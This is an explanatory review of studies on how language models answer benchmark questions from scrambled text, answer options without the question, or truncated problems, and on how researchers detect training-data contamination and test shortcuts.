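Many news questions ask for something the passage states outright, so a model can answer them by restoring the text and finding the answer in it. Restoring text seems to be partly a separate skill from answering questions. After Cao and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on scrambled Wikipedia text unrelated to their questions, its recovery rate on fully scrambled sentences rose from negative to positive.

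Mathematics problems also require calculation. On AQuA-RAT, a set of word problems with five options, scrambling the questions reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 52.8% to 29.9%, but GPT-4's only from 66.9% to 64.2%. After correction for guessing, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 41% to 12%. The test had no random-letter condition, so these results don't show how well the models could do with the numerals and options alone. It is also unclear whether GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to restore the questions or restored them but solved them incorrectly.

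Reading the restored text separates these two kinds of failure. Zhuo and colleagues inserted an invisible character after every visible one in GSM8K problems and checked whether Qwen3-30B wrote out a clean version before solving them. It got 93% of the answers right when its version was accurate, and still got 28% right when its version contained errors or left out something important. The problems aren't multiple choice, so blind guesses would rarely succeed. Some of the errors may not have affected the calculation, and the model may have remembered some problems, because GSM8K has been public since 2021. The researchers used Qwen3-30B to help sort the responses, so some may be in the wrong group.

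A model can benefit from recovering the clean text without writing it out. With 70% of the longer words shuffled, Qwen3-30B solved 51.3% of the problems, and it still solved 43.1% when it was instructed not to rewrite them. A response that doesn't include the restored text is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't reconstruct it.

### Results on newer models

The best models in recent tests solve fully scrambled problems almost as well as intact ones, as long as the numerals stay unchanged. Other models lose most of their accuracy. The table shows Zhuo and colleagues' results on GSM8K. In the last column, each word of three or more letters has one letter deleted, one replaced, two swapped and one added.

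| Model | Intact | All longer words shuffled | Four typos in each longer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 90.4% | 16.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8% | 71.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93.6% | 35.8% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.0% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

The study has no random-letter condition, but the typos can serve as a rough substitute because they destroy much of the information in the words and leave the numerals intact. If DeepSeek-Reasoner could solve the problems from the numerals and short words, it would have scored much higher than 16.0% on the text with typos. With 16.0% as the floor, its relative gain on shuffled text is about 95%. The true floor is probably lower, since some words survive the typos, but a floor of zero would raise the gain only to 96%. Reconstruction is therefore the best explanation of its score, although the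 model may have recalled some problems after recognising enough of the words.

Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help. With 70% of the longer words shuffled, Qwen3-235B scored 88.2% in its reasoning mode and 76.0% without it. With all of them shuffled, it did worse with reasoning (58.0%) than without (71.6%).

Far lighter damage can cause a larger drop if it affects the numbers. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) swapped two neighbouring characters in a tenth of the words in 100 GSM8K problems. GPT-5.4, the newest model in these tests, fell from 97% to 82% with reasoning off and from 96% to 73% with high reasoning effort. Unlike the tests above, these swaps could change numerals. If 48 becomes 84, a model that solves the new problem perfectly is still marked wrong because the answer key hasn't changed. In four smaller models, 77% of previously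 correct answers became wrong when a swap hit a number, compared with 33% when it didn't. Part of the drop therefore comes from changes to the problems and isn't evidence of bad reasoning.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives better evidence that the models were using the text. In problems that contained an added irrelevant sentence, they put typos either in that sentence or in the information needed for the answer. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points with typos in the needed information and by 2.5 points, which may be noise, with typos in the irrelevant sentence. A model that only recalled the answers should have done about equally well in both cases.

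Other recent studies find that the effect of typos depends on the model and the task. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) put a typo in every second, third or fourth word of legal multiple-choice questions. All three models did worse, by different amounts, and the paper suggests that typos might even change their ranking. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found larger drops in mathematics than in XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. At the highest level of noise, Qwen's accuracy in mathematics fell from about 40% to 27%, while even the weaker OLMo models lost less than 10 points on XNLI. These drops are hard to compare without knowing what guessing would score on each test. XNLI has three possible answers, so guessing scores about 33%. A model that falls from 50% to 40% on it has therefore lost more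 than half of its advantage over guessing.

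## Answer options without the question

Partial-input tests, which show a model only part of each item, became widely known through research on natural language inference, the task of judging sentence pairs like those in XNLI. Researchers later applied the method to multiple-choice tests by deleting the question and keeping the options. Language models still choose the right option far more often than they would by chance, and researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the tests or a skill of the models.

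### Classifying sentence pairs from one sentence

The first sentence of a pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. The premise can make the hypothesis true (entailment), make it false (contradiction) or leave it open (neutral), so the label shouldn't be predictable from the hypothesis alone. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a model on only the hypotheses in ten datasets. On six, it beat the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label. On SNLI, a large set of pairs based on image captions, it was right 69.0% of the time, against a baseline of 34.3%. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, above the best published result for models given both sentences (80.6%).

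Some of the cues came from the way people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, crowdworkers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) describes the habits they developed. Given a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote a contradiction by adding "not" (she is not taking money for them) and a neutral hypothesis by adding a purpose (she is providing for her family). A model that associates "not" with contradiction will often choose the right label without seeing the premise.

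To find such give-away words, Poliak and colleagues calculated how often each label occurs with each word:

p(label | word) = number of hypotheses with both the word and the label / number of hypotheses with the word

If "not" appeared in 100 hypotheses and 80 of them were contradictions, the value would be 0.8, and answering "contradiction" whenever "not" appears would be right 80% of the time. A word that appears only once always has a value of 1 for some label, so high values mean little for rare words.

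World knowledge can also make a hypothesis predictable. Poliak and colleagues accept that using such knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, but they are wary of models that use statistical quirks of a dataset. Kaushik and Lipton ran similar tests on reading comprehension in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* and found that models given only the question or only the passage often did surprisingly well.

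### Multiple-choice items with the question removed

These early tests trained a new model on each dataset, so it could learn the dataset's quirks from thousands of examples. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) was the first to show that prompted language models can also succeed after seeing only 5 to 25 worked examples. It tested Llama-2-70B, Falcon-40B, Mixtral and Phi-2 on the options from three benchmarks. ARC has school science questions, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. Given only the options, the models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama-2 on HellaSwag, where it scored 58.5%.

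HellaSwag is unusual because people wrote the correct continuations and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so an option's style may reveal its source. The researchers also trained T5, an older model, on the options alone. It reached 72.1% on HellaSwag but stayed close to the majority baseline on ARC. Because training T5 revealed no patterns to exploit in ARC, they conclude that the larger models succeeded on it by using general knowledge. However, ARC has far fewer training questions than HellaSwag, so T5 may have had too few examples to learn from.

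The study then tested three explanations for the success of the prompted models, starting with recall. The researchers showed the question but left the options blank, omitted them, or replaced all four with the correct answer. The models still had to give the letter of the right option, which they could identify only if they had memorised the item. Accuracy was barely above the majority baseline in one case and no better than the baseline in the others. This is good evidence against memorised letters, but a model could also have memorised the text of an answer. Having memorised "seven" as the answer to the ferry question won't help when all four options are "seven", but it will help when the original options appear without the question.

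Another possibility is that models favour certain options regardless of the alternatives, for example because correct answers seldom contain "always". To test this, the researchers showed each option separately and asked whether it was correct. They converted these judgements into a score comparable to accuracy with four options:

- 0.25 if the model rejects every option, since it would then have to guess
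- 0 if it accepts at least one option but rejects the correct one
- 1 divided by the number of accepted options if the correct one is among them

A model that accepts "seven" and "nine" on the ferry item would score 0.5. On ARC and MMLU, these scores were lower than the accuracy with all four options visible, which suggests that the models benefited from comparing the options. On HellaSwag, Mixtral and Phi-2 did better when they judged each option separately, so preferences for single options could explain their results. The conversion may underestimate such preferences, because a model that finds one option slightly more plausible but rejects all four scores only 0.25.

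The last explanation was that the models worked out the missing question. The researchers asked each model to write a question that fitted the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this gave about the same accuracy as the options alone. Replacing the model's question with a random one from the same benchmark lowered accuracy in 11 of the 12 combinations, so the models made some use of the questions they had written.

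For Llama-2 on ARC, the researchers examined 50 cases where this method gave the right answer. In 43 of them, one of the options answered the guessed question, and 18 of those 43 guesses (42%) had the same meaning as the original question. In 50 cases where the method failed, no guessed question matched the original. In another sample of 100, 28 guessed questions matched the original, 57 were different but had an answer among the options, and 15 had no answer among them. A person with access to Google then marked the options that answered each guessed question. Each question scored 1 divided by the number of marked options if the correct one was among them, and 0 otherwise. The average was 100% for the matching questions, 29.3% for the different ones and 0% for the unanswerable ones. The 72 questions that didn't match therefore averaged about 23%, or about 28% if each unanswerable one counts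 as a blind guess. Either way, nearly all of the method's advantage over guessing in this sample came from recovering the original question.

That doesn't mean the models infer a question whenever they see only options. Agreement between the two methods on which items the models got right averaged 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It should have been higher if the models were always silently inferring a question, though randomness in their answers would also lower it.

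### Strategies in the reasoning traces

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test without worked examples on 12 newer models. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC from the options alone, or about 41% after adjusting for guessing. With only the options, writing a reasoning trace before answering significantly improved accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with at least 25 when the question was present. When GPT-5 Mini reasoned for longer, its accuracy with the options alone rose only slightly.

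The traces give some indication of how models choose an answer. One researcher read 180 traces from Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3 on ARC and identified five strategies. A second researcher independently labelled 20 of the traces, with 93% agreement.

| Strategy | Example |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Choosing "need energy to survive" because it is universally true |
| Eliminating options | Rejecting a food chain because spiders don't eat grass |
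| Describing patterns | Noticing that three of the options are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guessing that the question is about how to get reliable results |
| Using a shallow cue | Choosing 1.5 because it is the only number with a 5 in it |

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger consider only the last of these, shallow cues, a clear problem, because the others use skills the items are meant to test, or more advanced skills. Shallow cues were also the only strategy that clearly predicted failure on ARC, where they roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. On MMLU, no strategy predicted success or failure.

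Patterns and shallow cues are hard to tell apart. A model needs some knowledge of science to notice that three options are non-renewable, but choosing the fourth because it is different is a test-taking strategy. The same strategy counts as shallow when the odd one out differs in a way unrelated to the subject.

When a model's trace included a guess at the question, the guess matched the original in meaning for 83% of the ARC items it answered correctly and 9% of those it got wrong. On MMLU, the figures were 77% and 13%. Much of this gap is unsurprising, because a question guessed to fit a wrong option is unlikely to match the original. From the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum", one model guessed that the question asked for a renewable resource and chose trees. If it had chosen aluminum, it would probably have described a question about metals, which can't be the original if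 the correct answer is trees. The 83% match rate is more informative than the gap, but a model could also produce it by choosing the right option for a shallow reason and then inventing a question to fit.

*No Question, No Passage, No Problem* reports that models shown only the answer options of reading-comprehension items scored above the majority baseline on five benchmarks. Asking the models to eliminate options one by one, or to imagine a passage that would justify an option, gave similar accuracy to showing the options alone. The paper takes this similarity as a sign of genuine reasoning, but it is weak evidence of a similar process, because two methods can each get half the items right without getting the same ones right.

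### How far to trust the traces

A trace may not describe how the model reached its answer, so Balepur, Desai and Rudinger ran three checks. Models kept the same answer with and without a trace far more often than chance. Given a trace, GPT-5 correctly identified the model's chosen option more than 90% of the time. Finally, they altered the options of 42 ARC items that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the right answer or inserting "banana". The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration.

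We would also expect the first two results if the model had already settled on an answer and wrote the trace to justify it. The third shows that the model mentions obvious oddities in its traces, but it might still leave out a subtler cue, such as the length of an option. The researchers treat the traces only as "soft evidence".

A better test is to change an item in a way that the trace suggests should matter. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which is one that gives off heat. The options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the car engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. The researchers then replaced the car engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer but belongs in a kitchen. Gemini chose the glass bottle, on the grounds that the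 other three heat or preserve things. It still picked the odd one out, as the first trace had suggested, but this no longer gave the right answer. This example shows how a repair can work, but a single item can't show how often it would.

The prompt also affects accuracy. The researchers originally told the models to use "any strategy necessary". With a more standard prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on ARC with a reasoning trace fell from 52.9% to 49.4%, and the researchers attribute such drops mainly to models declining to answer. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option lowered it to 48.5%. Both figures are still about twice what guessing would give, so the original instruction explains only a small part of the success.

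### Recall of the options

*Artifacts or Abduction* found no evidence that recall explained its results, but Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) name contamination as the main cause in *Does Question Really Matter?*. They tested 17 open models on the options from six benchmarks. InternLM-2.5-7B was right on 74.9% of HellaSwag items without the question, compared with 89.2% with it. Shuffling the options made almost no difference. On ARC, the models' average accuracy went from 38.4% to 38.2%. When the researchers kept the correct option but replaced the others with wrong options from other questions, Qwen2-72B's accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%. They suspected that models had memorised particular sets of options along with the answers.

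To test this, they contaminated Llama-2-7B by training it on test items from 15 MMLU subjects. Its accuracy with the options alone rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others. Most of the gain was therefore specific to the items in the training data, although the smaller rise on the other subjects suggests that the model also learned something more general.

The experiment proves that contamination can cause this kind of success, but not that it caused the original models' success. The drop after replacing the wrong options doesn't prove that either, because a model that infers the question from the options would do worse, as would one that remembers the question. For example, "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum" suggest a question about renewable resources, and replacing three of them would remove that clue.

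The two studies' results are compatible if models remember the text of the right answer but not its letter. Such a model would fail the recall prompts in *Artifacts or Abduction*, which ask for a letter, but would still find the right option after shuffling. Testing the same models on new questions would be more informative, because success on those couldn't come from recall.

Cues can exist without contamination. Without using the questions or the answer key, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, combined the options of each item into a search query, retrieved related passages from Wikipedia, and counted how many were closest in meaning to each option. Always choosing the option with the most passages scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. In all three question sets, two of which were private university exams, correct answers tended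 to have more passages than incorrect ones. A language model trained on more text about one option than the others could benefit from this cue without having been trained on the exam.

### A flaw in the test or a skill of the model

Options-only success arguably shows a flaw, because an item is supposed to measure whether a model can answer its question, and a correct choice is poor evidence of that if the options give the answer away. People also rarely give a language model a list of possible answers, so skill at choosing between them may be of little use in practice. The concern is greatest for cues that come only from how someone built the dataset, like the difference between human and machine writing in HellaSwag.

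Defenders of the models reply that inferring the question can take knowledge of the subject. A student who sees the options "oil", "coal", "trees" and "aluminum" might guess that the question asks which resource is renewable, but still has to know the answer. Guessing the question and then answering it is a form of reconstruction, like unscrambling a passage, although the options only suggest the question and don't contain it. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger therefore think that accuracy from the options alone doesn't show that a model or a dataset is flawed.

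Both sides can be right about the same item, because a model may show real skill on an item that fails to measure what its author intended. Whether the item still measures the intended skill depends on what makes it difficult. If the renewable-resources item tests whether a model knows that trees are renewable, a model that infers the missing question still needs that fact. But if an item is meant to test a long calculation, a model can skip the calculation by guessing the topic from the four numbers and picking the most plausible one. The score should count as evidence for the intended skill only in the first case.

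*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran et al., 2026) uses this distinction to detect shortcuts. It reports one if models choose the right option without the question and the question they infer doesn't match the original. In one example, the options are a soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model that chooses the can because it is the only drink has used a shortcut, but a model that infers a question about recycling has in effect answered the original question. On 271 items, GPT-5's judgements about whether the questions matched agreed with a human's 82% of the time, compared with 64% for always reporting no shortcut.

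The rule can err in two ways. A model that guesses the right answer seldom produces a matching question, so the rule may label a lucky guess as a shortcut. BenchMarker reduces this risk by taking a majority vote of three models. A model that remembers an item from its training data may reproduce the question as well as the answer, and the rule then counts recall as skilled inference. BenchMarker separately searches the web for copies of each item, which should catch some of these cases.

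### Success without the question doesn't mean the model ignores it

A model that can answer without part of an item may still use that part when it is available. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They trained RoBERTa, an older language model, on SNLI. It was right 70% of the time when trained and tested on hypotheses alone, and 91% when it also had the premises. The researchers picked pairs that a simple model or the hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. For instance, one hypothesis said that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. This was false under the original premise, which put her in a green field, but became true when the researchers moved her to the Sahara.

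A model that kept the original label would get all of the rewritten pairs wrong. RoBERTa, given both sentences, got 76–90% of them right for five of the six kinds of label change in SNLI. On pairs that changed from neutral to entailment, it got only 42% right, not far above the 33% expected from guessing. On a related task with two possible labels, it got about 75% right. The model was clearly using the premise on most pairs, even though its training data was full of cues that made the premise unnecessary. Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input results "agnostic warning signs" because they show only that a model might be ignoring the rest of an item.

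The newer options-only results support the same conclusion. On ARC and MMLU, the models in the study by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger did much better with the question than without it, so the options can't explain their whole score. With the question present, models still used shallow cues in some traces, but usually to check an answer they had already worked out. For example, on a question about a turtle's speed, one model remarked that some of the options were too fast. On the harder Super GPQA benchmark, however, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R, answering without a reasoning trace, did little better with the question than without it, so much of their score may have come from the options.

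### Failure without the question doesn't clear the test

Low accuracy on a partial input is equally easy to overinterpret, because it shows only that the model tested found no useful pattern in the part it could see. Suppose every passage in a test is about a ferry that leaves two hours late. A model could always choose the option two hours before the departure time given in the passage, without understanding why it is correct. This shortcut needs both the passage and the options, so a test with the options alone would not reveal it.

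Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrate the problem with a deliberately trivial dataset. They add one code word to the premise and another to the hypothesis, and the pair determines the label. When the premise contains A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, F contradiction and D neutral. When the premise contains C, D means entailment, B contradiction and F neutral. Each code word goes equally well with all three labels, so neither word alone predicts the label. A model that sees both words can label every item correctly without understanding either sentence.

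Feng and colleagues also looked for such shortcuts in the real SNLI data. A model that saw only the hypothesis was right 70.1% of the time, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The extra word solved about 15% of the items that the hypothesis alone had left unsolved. In one case the word was "camera" and the hypothesis described a boy crying. The model answered "contradiction", probably because children near cameras in the training data were usually smiling. They consider the extra word useless to a human, but people do tend to smile for photographs, so it isn't obvious whether the model used a statistical quirk or knowledge of the world.

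### Reasoning models and the options

Multiple-choice questions have a common shortcut that needs both parts of the item. If a question asks for the solution of an equation, a model can insert each option into the equation and see which one works, without knowing how to solve it. Testing the options alone can't detect this. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, therefore kept the question and removed the options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and compared accuracy when models could reason about the options with accuracy when they had to produce the answer themselves. They call the difference, after allowing for guessing, exploitation:

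exploitation = (accuracy with options − 1/k) − accuracy without options × (k − 1)/k

Here k is the number of options. The formula compares a model's multiple-choice score with the score it would get by answering every question it can answer without options and guessing the rest. Suppose a model is right on 60% of the questions without options and 90% with four options. Guessing on the other 40% would add 10 points, for a total of 70%, so exploitation is 90 − 70 = 20 points.

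Before scores were adjusted for guessing, models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options than without them. The gap was larger for reasoning models, which are trained to write a reasoning trace before answering. In about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right only with the options, it had worked out an answer and picked the closest option.

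The formula measures how much the options help a model, whether or not the help is a shortcut, so "exploitation" is too harsh a name for some of what it includes. Options can show which units or how much precision the question calls for. The study graded answers without options strictly, so a model could lose points for the form of its answer.

Reasoning models were also better at choosing from the options alone, and even the weakest of them beat the best of the other models. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger found that a trace often makes no difference, but they compared the same model with and without one. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown compared different models, all of which could reason before answering, so the advantage may come from how developers trained the reasoning models, or from their greater knowledge, more than from the trace itself.

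Making the wrong options harder does not reliably stop models from answering correctly without the question. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has ten options per question instead of four. After adjustment for guessing, most models did worse with only MMLU-Pro's options than with only MMLU's, but two Mistral models did better. Reasoning models still gained more from MMLU-Pro's options than other models did from MMLU's. Adding the option "No other option is correct", as in STEER-ME, cut the reasoning models' advantage with the options alone by more than half.

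Another remedy is to have the model work out its answer before it sees the options, and then allow it only to name a letter. This largely stops models that can answer without further reasoning from working backwards from the options. A reasoning model may start reasoning again once the options appear, so a tester has to switch that off or grade the answer it gave before seeing them. That earlier answer is also more useful for finding out what went wrong, because the wrong option a model chooses is often misleading about its mistake, according to the 2026 summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*.

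## Truncated problems and recall from training data

Prompts with blank options can detect only a memorised answer letter. To test whether a model has memorised a problem's text, researchers cut the problem off partway and let the model continue. The missing part often contains numbers or conditions that nobody could infer, so a model that supplies them exactly has probably seen the problem before. The test is reliable only to the extent that the tester can rule out endings a model could predict.

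### Completing a problem from its opening

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, ran the test in four steps:

1. Keep the first 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem and delete the rest.
2. Give the model this opening as plain text, without instructions, and let it continue with the most probable token at each step.
3. Compare the continuation with the deleted text. The share of problems whose ending the model reproduces exactly is the *partial-prompt completion rate*.
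4. Check whether the continuation contains the correct answer. The share of problems for which it does is the *partial-prompt answer accuracy*.

One of the problems asks for how many integers n > 1 the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about the divisors of n, and answered that one. Nothing in the opening points to 2^24, so Qwen is very unlikely to have inferred it.

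### Qwen and Llama on old and new problems

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain why training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 mathematics problems. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the researchers suspected that the model had already memorised the problems. They compared MATH-500 with a version of LiveMathBench released in May 2025, after Qwen2.5. These are the results when the models saw the first 60% of each problem:

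| Model | Problems | Endings reproduced exactly | Correct from the first 60% | Correct from the whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0% | 2% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LiveMathBench | 0% | 1% | 0% |

The difference in reproduced endings is strong evidence that Qwen's training data contained much of MATH-500. The difference in answers is weaker evidence, because LiveMathBench is so hard that Qwen solved only 7% of its problems even when they were complete. Llama's 2.4% is uninformative, because this version could barely solve complete problems.

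Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta trained further to follow instructions, makes a fairer comparison. It solved 43.6% of the MATH-500 problems when they were intact and 15.0% when given only the first 60% of the text, keeping about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen kept about three-quarters. A correct answer to a truncated problem doesn't prove recall, because the first 60% is sometimes enough to solve it, as Llama's 15.0% shows, although Llama may have memorised some of the problems too.

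Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, but random rewards gave no reliable improvement. They conclude that contamination explains the gains on MATH-500. However, the new problems are long calculations with decimal answers, so being new is not the only way they differ from MATH-500. This experiment would therefore be weak evidence without the truncation results.

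### Why unseen problems supply the floor

Open-ended problems have no list of k options to set a chance baseline of 1/k. Their baseline is slightly above zero, because some answers are more common than others. If 2 is the answer to 3% of the problems in a test, a model that always answers 2 scores 3%. Llama-3.1-8B solved none of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, when given their full text. Given only the first 40% of each problem, it got one right through faulty reasoning.

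There is also no formula for the chance that a model will reproduce a text word for word without having seen it, so a tester has to measure it on similar text that the model can't have seen. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, did this with OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data ended, and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each.

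When the ending was 10 tokens long, the model reproduced 7.54% of the endings from its training data, compared with 1.84% of those from unseen passages. Prediction alone could therefore account for about a quarter of the apparent recall. With 50-token endings, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, so long exact matches are rarer but much better evidence of recall.

The same comparison gives a significance test for a single problem. If c of N unseen problems score at least as high as the problem in question, then:

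p = (1 + c) / (N + 1)

If one of 99 unseen problems scores at least as high as the suspect problem, the p-value is 2/100, or 2%. With only 60 unseen problems, it can't fall below 1/61, or about 1.6%, however well the model completes the suspect problem. The calculation is valid only if the unseen problems resemble the suspect one in source, format and length.

### Endings that a model can predict

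Where a problem is cut matters a lot, as this invented AIME-style example shows: "A bag contains 7 red and 5 blue marbles. Ana draws 3 without looking. The probability that all 3 are red is m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n."

| Cut | Last words the model sees | Ending it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| After about 40% | Ana draws 3 without | looking. The probability that all 3 are red is m/n, where m and n are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n. |
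| After about 80% | is m/n, where m and n | are relatively prime positive integers. Find m+n. |

A model that has learned the style of AIME problems can predict the second ending from the opening, because many of them end this way. The first ending is harder to predict, since "without replacement" is a more usual phrase than "without looking" and the problem could just as well have asked about two red marbles. A model that completes the problem with both "looking" and three red marbles was probably trained on it.

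A correct answer after the later cut isn't evidence of recall, because the remaining text is enough to find the probability, 35/220 = 7/44, and so the answer, 7 + 44 = 51. After the earlier cut, a model could still reach 51 by guessing that the question is about three red marbles.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a way to discount common endings. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" only because that is a common placeholder name. They therefore divide the probability of an ending after its own opening by its average probability after many other openings from the training data. If "John Doe" has a probability of 40% after this opening and 20% on average after the others, the ratio is only 2. In the largest Llama and OPT models they tested, 55–90% of the sequences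 that earlier methods would count as memorised didn't meet their standard.

The ratio doesn't solve the problem of forced endings, though. If the marble problem had used the letters u and w, "Find u+w" would be very likely after that opening and very unlikely after most others, so the ratio would be high even for a model that had never seen the problem.

### False alarms on unseen problems

*How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) audited the truncation test by running it on seven open models, using MATH-500 and the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 AIME. The 2026 problems are newer than all seven models, so any success on them must come from prediction.

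Besides exact matches, Anand used ROUGE-L, a looser measure based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Anand trimmed each continuation to the length of the real ending, so the score is the length of this sequence divided by the length of the ending. Anand flagged a problem as possibly memorised if the score was at least 0.75. Six words matching in order are enough to flag an eight-word ending, but a 25-word ending needs 19.

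With 60% of each AIME problem visible, no model reproduced an ending exactly. ROUGE-L flagged 2.1% of cases across the models, and 6.7% for the model with the highest rate. With 80% visible, even exact matching flagged 8.6% of cases, and 6.2% on the 2026 problems alone. The hidden 20% is often only a request like "Find m+n", which a model can guess without having seen the problem. These false alarms don't undermine Wu and colleagues' figure of 54.6%, which is for exact matches with 60% visible.

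On MATH-500, Anand's test flagged models more often when fewer words were missing. At 60%, it flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the problems with at most eight missing words, but on 5.5% of those with 25 or more. All seven models showed the same pattern, and about half to three-quarters of each model's flags came from the shortest endings. Short endings also come from short problems, which may be easier to memorise, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that these flags are false.

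Comparing different models on the same problem helps separate the two explanations. If a problem's opening determines its ending, unrelated models should also supply that ending. Anand kept a flag only if the median score of models from other families was below 0.5. At the 60% cut, this reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. Qwen's remaining share was similar at all three cuts (9.8%, 11.4% and 12.0%), as expected if it reflects recall more than the length of the ending.

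This comparison can also remove genuine recall, because a famous problem may be in every model's training data, and then all the models will complete it. Three of Anand's four families descend from Qwen models, so they may share some memorised problems.

A simpler precaution is to choose more carefully where to cut each problem. Anand recommends showing the model at most 60% of a problem, leaving at least 15 words to complete, and counting only exact matches.

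### Recall that the test misses

Failure to complete a problem is weak evidence that a model hasn't seen it. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B further. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the endings of 54.6% of them, but Anand found that R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reproduced only 2.6%. Anand raises the possibility that the extra training stopped the model from reciting the problems but left some of the benefit of having seen them. The audit didn't measure whether that benefit remained.

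The prompt's format can also hide recall. When Wu and colleagues put the truncated problems into Qwen's standard chat format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 20.2% correctly, compared with 53.6% without it. In a chat format, a model may respond to half a question by asking for the rest.

*KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test with images, checked whether three leading models had memorised its questions. Given an image and the first 35% of a question, the models mostly refused to continue or wrote something unlike the original. Naming the exam and year didn't clearly improve the results. The paper reasonably concludes that it found no strong evidence of memorisation, but a model that refuses to continue may still remember the question.

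Models may also assign a memorised text a probability that is unusually high but still far too low for the text to appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by comparing the probabilities it gave to passages of the book with those it gave to passages of a later book by the same author. They calculated that only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts.

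### Reworded and translated copies

Rewording defeats both the truncation test and the usual methods of removing test items from training data. Those methods often search for long runs of identical words, such as 13 in a row, so changing one word in every dozen avoids a match. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (Lan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Jack's 12-inch stack of books becomes Maria's pile of tomes, while the numbers and the answer, 160 pages per book, stay the same.

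They also showed that rewording problems lowered Qwen2.5-Math's score on the truncation test. They cut problems from its training data to their first 40% and let the model try each one 16 times. It reached the right answer at least once for 38.6% of the original problems from the MATH collection, but for only 19.1% of the reworded versions, which had the same content but not the wording the model had memorised.

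In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched for such copies in data used to train Olmo 3, matching by meaning instead of wording. They found at least one equivalent for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a harder set, CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these copies. Their definition of an equivalent is broad and includes training items that pose a more general version of the same task. A large collection of code is also very likely to contain equivalents of exercises as basic as flattening a nested list.

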